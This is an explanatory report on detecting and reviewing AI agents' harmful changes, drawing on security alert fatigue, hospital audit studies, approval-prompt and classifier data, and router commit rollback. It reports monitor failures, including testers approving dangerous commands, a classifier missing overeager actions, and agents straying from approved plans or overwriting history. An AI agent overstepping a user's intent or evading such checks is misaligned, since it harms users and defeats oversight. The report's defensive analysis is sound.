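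The customer already kept audit trails in the form of daily accounting records, originally produced to support billing, which staff turned into weekly or monthly reports. Most of the reports went to data processing staff, and few reached the people who used or sponsored the data. According to the consultancy, audit trails in general were "almost never geared to the needs of the security officers", and anyone who worked with the raw accounting records was "overwhelmed with data". It proposed a daily program to screen out ordinary use and list the rest, and a second program to show the full detail behind any listed item. It expected nearly all the listed exceptions to be harmless, a problem security teams still struggle with today.

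Software can flag unusual records by matching them against fixed rules, by comparing them with past behaviour, or by looking for a reason for each record and flagging those without one.

### Fixed rules

With a fixed rule, someone describes a kind of record in advance and software flags every record that matches. The 1980 prototype had limits on how long a user stayed connected, how many characters they transferred and how many files they used. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) gives a modern example from SigmaHQ, a public collection of security rules. This rule flags any use of certutil, a Windows program, to encode a file, because intruders can do this to smuggle data out. A note in the rule warns that legitimate encoding will also trigger it.

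A company could write similar rules for its agents, such as flagging any merge of two contacts with different birth dates, any deletion of more than 100 records, or any email to an address outside the customer database. Such rules need no past data, and the reviewer can see at once why a record was flagged. But a rule catches only what its author thought of, which is why the rule for failed operations missed the merge of the father and son.

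Broader rules catch more but create more work. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of rules for detecting network intrusions, found that rules created significantly more unnecessary work for analysts when they matched a general characteristic of malicious behaviour, relied on an indirect sign of it, or did not distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. Even a few rules can overwhelm a team. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026), Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues observed a company where six rules produced 15,060 alerts in a week.

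### Departure from a baseline

The 1980 prototype also compared each user with their own past. It worked in four steps:

1. Group a user's sessions by the set of files they used.
2. For each group, work out the mean and standard deviation of measures such as computer time and connection time.
3. Flag a new session if any measure is more than 2.58 standard deviations from its mean.
4. Add the new session to the history.

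The consultancy thought this threshold would flag about 5% of sessions, but for a normally distributed measure the figure is 1%. The prototype's history record held four such measures, so if they varied independently, the threshold would flag about 4% of ordinary sessions by chance.

The report also shows how a baseline can single out the wrong people. It compares five users' logons, hour by hour, on two dates about 20 days apart, and adds up the squared differences for each user. The scores were 0, 8, 11, 41 and 107, and the consultancy expected the program to flag the top two. These users may have kept irregular hours. According to the report, unusual hours can't be detected for someone who might log on at any hour of any day.

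A baseline would work well for detecting sudden changes in the volume of an agent's work. If an agent normally merges about ten pairs of customers a night and one night merges 200, software can flag it even if no one foresaw the fault. A baseline would not help with a single bad merge on a normal night. The consultancy similarly conceded that no statistical method was likely to catch small abuses by authorised users, such as printing Snoopy calendars. A new agent has no history to compare with, and an existing agent's history may soon become misleading if the agent gets a new model or a new kind of task.

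Fixed rules and baselines can each catch some exceptions that the other misses. *A Progress Report on UNICOS Misuse Detection at Los Alamos* (Thompson, Jackson and colleagues, 1995) describes a system that used both on the laboratory's Cray supercomputers. The system compared users' activity with their history and tested it against experts' rules.

### Explaining away the normal

A hospital has a harder problem than the customer of 1980, because snooping in medical records looks like ordinary work. A nurse uses the same login and screen to open a neighbour's record as to open a patient's. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) looks for legitimate accesses rather than suspicious ones. It assumes that every legitimate access has a reason and that the hospital's database usually contains that reason, so software can set aside the accesses it can explain.

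An explanation here is a chain of records that leads from the patient to the employee who opened the file. If Alice has an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her record. If her appointment is with Dr Mike, who works in the same department as Dave, the chain is longer but still leads to Dave. An appointment with someone who has no connection to Dave does not explain why he in particular opened the record. Each type of chain is a template that software can run as a query over the whole log.

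Fabbri and LeFevre tried this on a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 employees to the records of 124,000 patients. They started with four templates: the employee had an appointment with the patient, had seen the patient at a visit, had written a document for the patient, or had opened the record before. Appointments normally name only the doctor, so they didn't explain why a nurse had opened a record. The researchers therefore used software to find groups of employees who tended to open the same patients' records, and accepted an appointment with one member of a group as a reason for another member to open the record.

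| Accesses tested | What could explain them | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All | Appointment, visit or document with that employee, or an earlier access | 90% |
| All, on day seven | The same, plus working groups | Over 94% |
| First accesses only | Appointment, visit or document with that employee | 11% |
| First accesses only, on day seven | Templates found by software, including groups and orders for tests and medicines | About 73% |

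The 94% figure is correct, but most of it comes from repeat accesses. The log contained about 500,000 distinct employee-patient pairs, so roughly 4 million of the 4.5 million accesses, or 89%, must have been repeats. The appointments, visits and documents added only about one percentage point to that. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) cites the 94% as the share of accesses that explanations could account for, which makes the method sound better at telling accesses apart than it was.

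An earlier access is a reasonable explanation for a doctor who sees the same patient all week, but accepting it would also excuse a snoop who keeps returning to the same record. The software would flag the snoop's first look. If the reviewer let that one pass, all the later ones would count as explained.

Fabbri and LeFevre also mixed in fake accesses, which paired employees and patients at random, to check whether their templates would wrongly explain them. With one set of working groups, over 90% of the first accesses that the templates explained were real. When the researchers added the test and medicine orders, the share for groups of that size fell to 66%. Random fakes are easy to catch because a random employee rarely has any link to a random patient, but real snoops tend to look up people they know. If a nurse opens the record of a colleague who is a patient on the nurse's own ward,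 the working group makes the access look innocent.

Even a small remainder can be too much to read. If 6% of the week's accesses stayed unexplained, reviewers would have 270,000 to read, which would take 2,250 hours at 30 seconds each. Many of the unexplained accesses had a common cause. The department with the most was a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines all over the hospital, and the data did not record which patients they had treated. Adding their job sheets to the database would probably explain more accesses than any improvement in the software.

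### Explaining an agent's changes

The same approach could work for agents if software treats a change as explained when the task called for it. The chain would run from the changed record, through the company's data, to the instruction. In the tidied customer database, the templates might be:

- A corrected town is explained if the task asked for spelling corrections and the new spelling matches the postcode.
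- A new dialling code is explained if the task asked for missing codes and the code matches the customer's address.
- A merge is explained if the task asked for duplicates to be removed and the two records share a personal email address, a mobile number or a date of birth.

Software could clear most of the 300 changes this way in seconds. The father and son share none of the three personal details, so the software would leave their merge for review, along with perhaps a dozen others where a detail was missing.

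This works only if the last template is strict. If the same name and employer were enough, the merge would count as explained. The instruction to remove duplicates doesn't explain the merge on its own, just as Alice's appointment with a stranger doesn't explain Dave's access, because it gives no reason to merge these two customers in particular.

The evidence should come from outside the agent's run. The agent's commentary would only repeat its mistake, and the agent may have copied the father's birth date into the son's record an hour before merging the two. The software should compare the values from before the run started. The software also needs a checkable instruction. "Clean up the contacts" could mean almost anything, so a company that gives such instructions would need a person or a language model to judge what they covered. The method also can't find work that the agent should have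 done and didn't, because there is no change to explain.

### How many flags are real

With any method, the value of a flag depends heavily on how rare harmful changes are. Three numbers determine precision, the share of flagged changes that are harmful: the base rate (the share of all changes that are harmful), the detection rate (the share of harmful changes that get flagged) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless changes that get flagged).

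With six harmful changes among the company's 12,000 a day, the base rate is 0.05%. Suppose the software flags 90% of harmful changes and 2% of harmless ones. It then raises 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 real flags and 11,994 × 0.02 = 240 false ones, about 245 in all. Precision is 5.4 ÷ 245, or 2.2%. In general:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

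| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flags a day | Real flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 245 | 5.4 | 2.2% |
| 100% | 2% | 246 | 6 | 2.4% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 29 | 5.4 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 27 | 3 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.045% | 11 | 5.4 | 50% |

Perfect detection would barely improve precision, but cutting false alarms by 90% would raise it from 2.2% to 18%. The company would need a better test to do this, because making the existing one stricter would probably also make it miss more real exceptions, as in the row with 50% detection.

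People often underestimate this effect because a false-alarm rate of 2% sounds like 98% accuracy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, credits Axelsson with showing formally that even a very accurate detector produces too many false alarms when attacks are rare. The term "false positive rate" is also confusing, because some people use it for the share of harmless records that get flagged and others for the share of flags that are false. In the first row, the rate would be 2% by the first definition and almost 98% by the second.

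The company partly controls the base rate because it chooses where to apply a test. Suppose 200 of the daily changes are merges and two of those are wrong. A test for merges alone, with the same 90% detection rate and 2% false alarm rate, would raise about six flags a day, and 31% of them would be real errors. This is a good reason to build separate tests for the types of change that most often go wrong.

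Even with a precision of 2.2%, flagging could in theory save reviewers a lot of time. At 30 seconds each, the 245 flags take two hours to read, and they contain 5.4 of the six harmful changes that would otherwise take 100 hours to find. If reviewers missed 30% of the harmful changes among the flags, they would still catch nearly four a day. But this assumes that they keep reading carefully after weeks in which 44 of every 45 flags were false.

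### When there are too many flags

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from too many alerts, most of them false. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, measured the load at a working security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's alerts. According to Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's summary, the centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about two to 13, were true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason. The rules behind these alerts were working as written, so removing them required adding information about the business to the rules rather than improving detection.

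Experiments suggest that frequent false alarms also make people worse at telling real alarms from false ones. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites work by Dutt and colleagues, who trained people on simulated alarms of which either 52% or 12% were real. When both groups then judged a set with 32% real alarms, those trained on the higher share caught more of the threats and raised fewer false alarms. However, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues, who argued that false positives did not significantly affect operations at the security centres they studied.

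Hospitals have had the same problem without any detection software. Many let staff open records outside their normal role through an exception procedure, whose use is supposed to be audited. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such exceptions and found that they were used too often and too widely to count as exceptions. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian thesis, simulated the necessary audit and concluded that a large hospital could not check all these entries, and that checking even a few per cent would be a very large job.

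If ordinary care keeps triggering the exception procedure, the access rules don't fit the work, and the hospital should change them rather than add reviewers. The same applies to an agent that needs special permission 200 times a night.

When flags can't be made much rarer, ranking helps people start with the alerts most likely to be real. Uetz and colleagues tested risk-based alerting, which ranks an alert higher if its rule is severe, if the same machine has set off many alerts or several different kinds, if that kind of alert is rare, or if it doesn't recur on a regular schedule. Across eight sets of alerts from one company and four test networks, a true alert outranked a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% when they sorted by severity alone and 50% with no ranking.

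That is a large improvement, but analysts still have a lot to read. If 8% of false alerts outrank the average true one, an analyst with 15,000 false alerts a week must read about 1,200 of them before reaching it, compared with 4,200 when alerts are ranked by severity alone. An attack often sets off several alerts, and the analyst needs to recognise only one, so they may find it sooner in practice. An agent's honest mistake is less likely to set off several alerts. The bad merge was one routine operation among many and would rank near the bottom.

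When a rule flags too many harmless events, people usually add an exclusion to stop it from flagging a particular harmless case. One SigmaHQ rule flagged the deletion of important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades to Microsoft's antivirus program kept setting it off, so the maintainers excluded deletions by machine accounts. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran think such decisions are usually sensible when people make them, and studied what happened to the exclusions afterwards. Over nine years, SigmaHQ's maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. An exclusion was just as likely to remain when its rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular method of attack.

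Many of these exclusions may still be right, and a public collection isn't the same as a company's own settings. But while someone is responsible for adding an exclusion when the noise appears, no one is responsible for removing it later. Some exclusions are also easy to exploit. An intruder with no special privileges could satisfy 64% of those based on a file's location or name by choosing a suitable filename.

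In the customer database, an administrator who has checked 40 merges of people with the same name and employer, and found them all correct, might well exclude such merges from flagging. The merge of the father and son would then never reach the queue, and precision would go up. A company can calculate its precision from the flags its reviewers have closed, but not its detection rate, because those flags don't include the harmful changes that were missed. Each exclusion should therefore have an owner, a reason and an expiry date, and somebody should occasionally look at a few of the changes it hides.

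### When nobody acts on a good flag

The American retailer Target had bought good detection software before thieves stole 40 million customers' card details in late 2013. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which committee staff compiled from press reports and expert analyses, Target's detection system raised an alert on 30 November, when the thieves installed software to move the stolen data out. It raised more on 2 December, when the thieves updated their software and data began to leave. Target learned of the breach from the Justice Department on 12 December.

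Target's staff apparently reviewed the alert and misjudged it. According to the Star Tribune's *Target missed multiple data breach warnings, Senate report says*, the company's finance chief told the Senate that its systems had detected some of the activity and passed it to the security centre, where staff evaluated it. The alert's name, "malware.binary", would not have helped, and Senate staff thought it could have passed for a false positive if the system gave frequent alarms. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) compares the case with that of Neiman Marcus, another retailer, where staff dismissed almost 60,000 alarms as false.

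Capita, a British outsourcing company that runs pension schemes, had a much clearer alert. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reconstructed the events of March 2023 in the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025):

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 March, about 08:00 | An employee downloads a malicious file, and an alert follows within ten minutes |
| About four hours later | The intruder controls an administrator's account |
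| 24 March, 18:07 | Capita quarantines the employee's computer |
| 29–30 March | Nearly a terabyte of data leaves the network |
| 31 March | The intruder deploys ransomware |

Capita's alert was in plain English, with phrases like "Threat Alert – High", and it identified the computer. Capita had a written procedure for handling it and aimed to respond within an hour, but took 58 hours. The ICO concluded that a response within an hour, or even within four, would probably have confined the attack to one computer. The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) reports that the intruder instead stole the data of 6.6 million people and that Capita paid a fine of £14 million. The fine also covered weak controls on administrators' accounts.

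Capita blamed an unusually high number of alerts. High-priority alerts had doubled in March, but the company had met its target for fewer than 30% of them in every month since November. It managed only 19% in January, when there were fewer alerts, compared with 25% in March. Often only one analyst was on shift, although the ICO considered three typical for a company of that size. Managers knew about the problem, and in January 2023, two months before the attack, the company approved a request for more money made in September 2022.

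Capita also disputed that it had done nothing for 58 hours. It said that its software had stopped the suspicious process at once, and that its security team had raised a ticket to have the laptop removed because the team couldn't disconnect it themselves. The ICO pointed out that Capita's earlier answers hadn't mentioned stopping the process, and that the intruder's tools had already downloaded by then. If Capita's account of the ticket is right, the alert got through four of the five stages and then stalled because the team that understood it couldn't disconnect the laptop.

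### Telling the two failures apart

A manager can usually tell which failure is happening from the flags themselves, as long as the system records when each flag arrived, who closed it and when, and what the result was.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The day's flags would take longer to read than the reviewers have | Too many flags | Drop or narrow the rules with the lowest precision; rank the rest |
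| Most flags from one rule close for the same harmless reason | The rule doesn't know about a normal activity | Change the activity or the rule, or add an exclusion with an expiry date |
| Reviewers close flags faster than anyone could read them | Habit, after many false alarms | Have a second person recheck some closed flags |
| Flags pass their deadline although there are few of them | Nobody in particular is responsible | Name an owner, and a deputy for holidays |
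| Reviewers mark flags as real, but the records stay wrong | The reviewer can't make the correction | Let the reviewer hold or reverse the change |
| Most deadlines pass, month after month | Too few people | Add reviewers' hours, or stop promising to read some flags |

Tuning has to be regular because the noise changes as the work does. A security standard that the ICO cites calls for organisations to adjust their alert thresholds at least monthly. It also makes sense to retune an agent's alerts whenever the agent gets a new job or a new model.

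Each flag should be owned by one person, not a shared mailbox. Under another standard cited in the Capita case, organisations should have personnel "dedicated to respond to alerts". A company that flags 29 changes a day hardly needs a dedicated team, but the salesperson who knows the account needs those few minutes set aside. Each flag should also describe the problem in words the owner will understand. The salesperson can check "Same name and employer, but different birth dates", but "merge anomaly" would be about as unhelpful as "malware.binary".

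Capita's one-hour target was shorter than the four hours the intruder needed, so the deadline was adequate, but nothing happened automatically when it passed. If nobody handles a flag in time, it should go to a second person early enough for them to act, or the system should take some safe action by itself.

When most flags are false, acting on them automatically disrupts legitimate work. Target's detection software could delete malicious files automatically, but Target had turned that function off. Experts quoted in *Target ignored its own warning system* said that the vast majority of the product's customers did the same, because the software sometimes mistook legitimate data for malware and halted email and web traffic. Holding back an agent's merge does far less harm. At 29 flags a day, about 24 harmless changes would have to wait for a person, and if they are merges, the only effect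 is that some duplicate customer records stay in the database a little longer. Holding back emails to customers is riskier, since a reply delayed for three days may do more damage than a slightly wrong one. Flags on emails should therefore go to a second person within the hour.

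## Requiring acknowledgment or approval

Capita's alert could wait 58 hours because nothing happened when its deadline passed. An obvious remedy is to make somebody respond before the alert will go away or the work can continue. There are at least four ways to do this, shown here with the merge of the father and son:

| Design | What the person does | If nobody responds | What a response shows |
|---|---|---|---|
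| Acknowledgment | Clicks to confirm having seen the merge | The merge stands | Somebody clicked |
| Approval prompt | Allows or refuses the merge beforehand | The agent waits | Somebody clicked, in time to stop it |
| Response with content | Types a reason, or answers a question about the two customers | Depends on the system | Somebody typed something, or looked up the answer |
| Automatic reversal | Confirms a merge that has already happened | The system undoes the merge | Somebody came back before the deadline |

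### Clicking to confirm that a record was seen

The best evidence on acknowledgment comes from hospitals. When a radiologist sees a possible tumour on a scan, the doctor who ordered the scan has to act on it. At a Veterans Affairs hospital in Houston and its satellite clinics, radiologists marked such results as critical, and an alert appeared in a window on the doctor's screen. Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009) tracked 1,196 of these alerts in *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*.

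They counted an alert as acknowledged if a clinician opened it within two weeks. They then read the patients' files to find out whether anyone had acted within four weeks, and telephoned clinicians to check where the files showed no response.

| | Acknowledged | Not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 979 | 217 |
| Followed up in time | 908 | 196 |
| Not followed up in time | 71 (7.3%) | 21 (9.7%) |

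The gap of 2.4 percentage points could easily be chance, but a true benefit of nearly seven points would also fit the data, so the study doesn't prove that acknowledgment is useless. But it shows that acknowledgment is a poor guide to whether anyone acted. A manager who followed up every unacknowledged alert would have chased 196 results that somebody was already handling and missed 71 of the 92 that nobody was handling. Of those 92 patients, 11 had a new cancer.

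Clicking to open an alert may even have done some harm, because it removed the alert from the window. A doctor who opened one between patients, meaning to order another scan later, no longer had a reminder. Singh and colleagues recommended that alerts stay on the screen until the clinician signs and states what they have done.

Sending the alert to two people didn't help either. After adjustment for other factors, these alerts had about twice the odds of going unread and of going without timely follow-up. Each recipient may have assumed the other would act, and seven of the clinicians the researchers telephoned said the result was somebody else's job.

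A phone call from the radiologist looked much more effective. Clinicians failed to follow up 3 of 206 results that came with a call, compared with 84 of 745 that came as an alert alone. But radiologists mostly called about emergencies, which doctors would have hurried to deal with anyway. In a later study, *Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers* (Meyer, Murphy and Singh, 2016), investigators emailed and telephoned doctors about particular patients whose results were overdue. If a doctor still did nothing, the investigators went to the clinic's director, but even then some results were not followed up.

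### What people do with approval prompts

An approval prompt should work better than an acknowledgment because it comes before the harm. The largest body of data comes from Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's prompts. In March, Anthropic had reported 93%.

Neither figure shows that people are careless. If 97% of an agent's actions are harmless, a user who studies every prompt will also approve 97% of them. Finding out whether people read the prompts requires showing them a dangerous action and seeing whether they approve it.

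Anthropic tested whether people would approve a clearly dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, a model that reads an agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky.

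The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also says how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943. The testers refused just 5% of the commands that the classifier let through, a lower rate than for the commands it stopped.

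At the testers' overall rate, a company that asked for approval of all 12,000 of its agents' daily changes would stop fewer than one of the six harmful ones. The true number may be even lower, because merging two customer records doesn't look dangerous.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

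The 17% is arguably more worrying, because five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command after seeing few other prompts, so a long session can't be the whole explanation. They may already have had the habit of clicking through prompts, or they may not have understood the command. They may also not have cared much what happened to a machine that wasn't theirs, which is the main reason to doubt that the 13.6% would hold for developers working on their own projects.

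Anthropic was also justifying a product change. In the announcement, it made the classifier the default instead of prompts for most paying users, and it advertises that agents can then work longer without interruption. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thinks the basic finding is right (*Willison (2026), in Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). He thinks people who have to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't behave safely, but he notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

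Clearly dangerous commands also exclude the cases where a person can contribute most. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier had to infer what "clean up" meant, which the user already knew.

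Anthropic also looked at sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose between the two modes themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

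When Claude shows the same users a plan for the whole task, they reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual actions. Users probably reject many of those plans because they prefer a different approach, so 39% isn't the share of plans with a dangerous error. Still, it suggests that people who approve single commands with little scrutiny will exercise judgment over a plan.

The agent presents a plan once, before the work starts, and in ordinary language. In the customer database, the plan might say that the agent will merge any two contacts with the same name and employer. An administrator reading that could well think of relatives who share both. If the agent instead asked for approval of each merge, the same administrator would see dozens of pairs of matching names, all of which looked like duplicates.

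Approving a plan protects the company only as far as the agent follows the plan, and the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents often don't. The software therefore needs to compare each action with the approved plan and stop the agent when it deviates.

### How people get used to warnings

People habituate to warnings quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning, and kept falling after that.

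*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) found the same thing in behaviour. Over three weeks, people became substantially less likely to heed warnings about permissions, but the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), a summary by the researchers' own university, reports that small changes in appearance led people to heed warnings 20% more of the time.

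A company could easily vary its approval prompts in this way. This would help people who no longer notice the prompt, but it would be less useful to an administrator who examines the merge and finds nothing wrong with it.

The habit can also come from other notifications. Vance, Eargle and colleagues argue in *The Fog of Warnings* that people who have learned to ignore unimportant notifications may carry this over to security warnings. If so, years of cookie banners and update reminders may lead a reviewer to pay less attention to even a company's first approval prompt. This might explain some of the cases in which testers approved a dangerous command early in the session.

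People who tire of prompts can often turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point skipped permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. This fits the heavier use of auto-approval among experienced users. If a company requires approval for every action, users may therefore turn off the few prompts it needs along with the rest.

### Asking for a reason

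If a click is too easy, the company could make the person type something. Hospitals have long experience of this with drug alerts. When a doctor orders a drug that may react badly with one the patient already takes, the ordering system shows a warning. The doctor can override it, and many systems prompt the doctor for a reason.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Experts who reviewed the cases judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study and the kind of alert, so these override rates, like the 97% approval rate, don't prove carelessness.

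*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant alerts about drug interactions. Doctors there still overrode 60% of the remaining alerts. The researchers examined eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode the most. They judged 68% of these overrides appropriate. The other 158 put a patient at some avoidable risk.

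The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts are rarely informative. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts in a year. The reason was "will monitor as recommended" in 33% of cases and "will adjust the dose as recommended" in another 27%. Both may be sincere, but a doctor can give either without reading which drugs the alert was about, and because both are promises, nobody can check them at the time. An administrator reviewing an agent's merges would soon settle on a similar stock reason, such as "checked, same person".

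A randomised trial at the University of Pennsylvania tested whether requiring clinicians to respond to an alert makes any difference. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts about prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with a common type of painkiller that also raises the risk of bleeding. One group got a commercial alert that needed no response. The other got an alert meant to make them pause and enter a specific reason for overriding it, according to the trial's registry entry on MedPath, *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*.

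Clinicians gave up the order after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of those that didn't. The researchers had expected a significant improvement but didn't find one. A modest benefit is still possible, because the odds of an inappropriate order could have been anywhere from about 30% lower to more than twice as high with alerts that required a response.

### Alerts that block the order

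Strom's group also tried a much stronger alert, for orders that combined warfarin with an antibiotic that is dangerous to take with it. The alert was "nearly" a hard stop, so it came close to blocking the order. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, clinicians gave the desired response to 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group.

The university's review board ended the trial after six months. The alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the two drugs, although none came to harm. Strom said afterwards that such alerts "should be used extremely judiciously" and only where there is no alternative, such as when a pregnant patient is prescribed a drug that causes birth defects (HCPLive). Staff may also tolerate hard stops only while they are rare. A review quoted by TechTarget mentions a study that attributed staff acceptance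 to how seldom the alerts appeared.

The two trials involved different drugs and different control groups, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast is large. Requiring clinicians to give an explanation had no detectable effect in the first trial, whereas making the order hard to place changed what clinicians did about half the time in the second.

The wider literature is more favourable to alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing. The proportion was lower in the more rigorous studies. Of the 12 randomised trials of alerts that interrupt the clinician, 8 found a benefit, compared with 50 of the 56 studies without randomisation. Only 12 of those 56 allowed for seasonal changes in prescribing.

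This is reasonable evidence that having a drug alert does some good, but we can learn little from it about whether an alert works better when it requires a response. All four studies that used only passive alerts also reported an improvement, although none was randomised.

As with the four patients, some of an agent's work can't wait. A merge can be left until Monday, but a customer who has reported a gas leak needs a prompt reply.

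### Changes that undo themselves

Network engineers developed a different answer because they often configure a router over the same network that the router carries. One wrong line can cut the engineer off, and then someone has to travel to the machine to correct it.

Juniper's *Commit the Configuration*, a manual for the company's routers, describes a command called "commit confirmed" that deals with this:

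1. The engineer edits a draft of the configuration while the old one keeps running.
2. The engineer enters "commit confirmed". The router checks the draft for syntax errors and puts it into effect temporarily.
3. The engineer makes sure that everything works and confirms the change within ten minutes, or another period chosen in advance.
4. If no confirmation arrives, the router goes back to the previous configuration and sends a message to everyone logged in.

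Other manufacturers have copied or reinvented the idea. IP Infusion's *Commit Rollback* describes a version that waits 300 seconds by default.

An engineer who has lost the connection can't confirm the change, so the worst mistake is undone automatically. Confirming also shows that the connection survived. Mike (2022), an engineer writing on a mailing list for network operators, had made typing errors that meant sending somebody to a site hours away. He wrote that with "commit confirmed" these "are now a thing of the past".

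People do forget to confirm changes. DeLong (2022), in *junos config commit question*, replies to an engineer who uses an egg timer as a reminder, because the router discards good changes if they aren't confirmed in time. The engineer's main complaint is that the router beeps only after discarding them. This is annoying but not serious, since the router keeps up to 49 earlier configurations and one command restores the lost changes.

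An agent's changes seldom fit the method so well. A bad merge doesn't lock the administrator out of anything, so a confirmation would show only that the administrator had returned to the screen. The company also needs to be able to undo the change completely, which it can't do with a HubSpot merge unless somebody has saved both records first. If 200 good changes will be reversed at noon unless they are confirmed, the administrator will probably select them all and click "confirm".

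Letting a change expire unless someone approves it works better for a single change whose loss somebody would notice. If an agent gives a contractor access to a folder, the access could expire that evening unless the folder's owner confirms it. A contractor who needs the folder will complain the next morning. If the contractor shouldn't have had access, the expiry removes it, although it can't recover any files already copied.

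Juniper also lets administrators require a comment with every change, and the router rejects any change without one. The comments help whoever later has to work out why the configuration looks as it does. As a check on the engineer's attention, the requirement has the same weakness as the doctors' reasons, because an engineer can satisfy it by typing "fix".

### Whether a signature at least fixes responsibility

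A manager might accept all of this and still want the signature. If something goes wrong, the company will know who approved it, and approvers may take more care because of that.

Making one person responsible helps, but that person has to be named before the alert arrives. Follow-up on the Houston results failed more often when two people received the alert, and Singh and colleagues wanted every hospital to specify who must act on an abnormal result. A signature collected afterwards only records who clicked, and even that record was unreliable at the financial technology startup where an agent session used the lead's account.

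There is also little sign that having to answer for a decision makes people read more carefully. Doctors are already responsible for what they prescribe, under their own names and with a patient's health at stake. Yet having to enter a reason did not make the clinicians in Strom and colleagues' study more cautious. None of these studies varied the threat of blame itself, so blame may have an effect they couldn't detect.

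Signatures can also make things worse by reassuring managers. In Anthropic's test, 910 of the 1,053 testers (about 86%) would have gone on record as approving a dangerous command. A company in that position would have a complete set of signatures and almost no protection. After an accident, it could discipline whoever had signed, but at that rate the next person in the job would probably sign too.

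If a company wants to hold people responsible for what they sign, it should be able to show that they had time to read the record, could have seen the error in it, and were free to refuse. The administrator who approved the merge at the end of a list of 300, from a screen that showed only matching names, may have been free to refuse but had neither the time to read the record nor a way to see the error. The responsibility for that merge lies with whoever designed the screen. A signature is fairer to everyone when it comes with a short statement of what the person checked, such as "compared the dates of birth", which somebody can verify.

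### When to require a response

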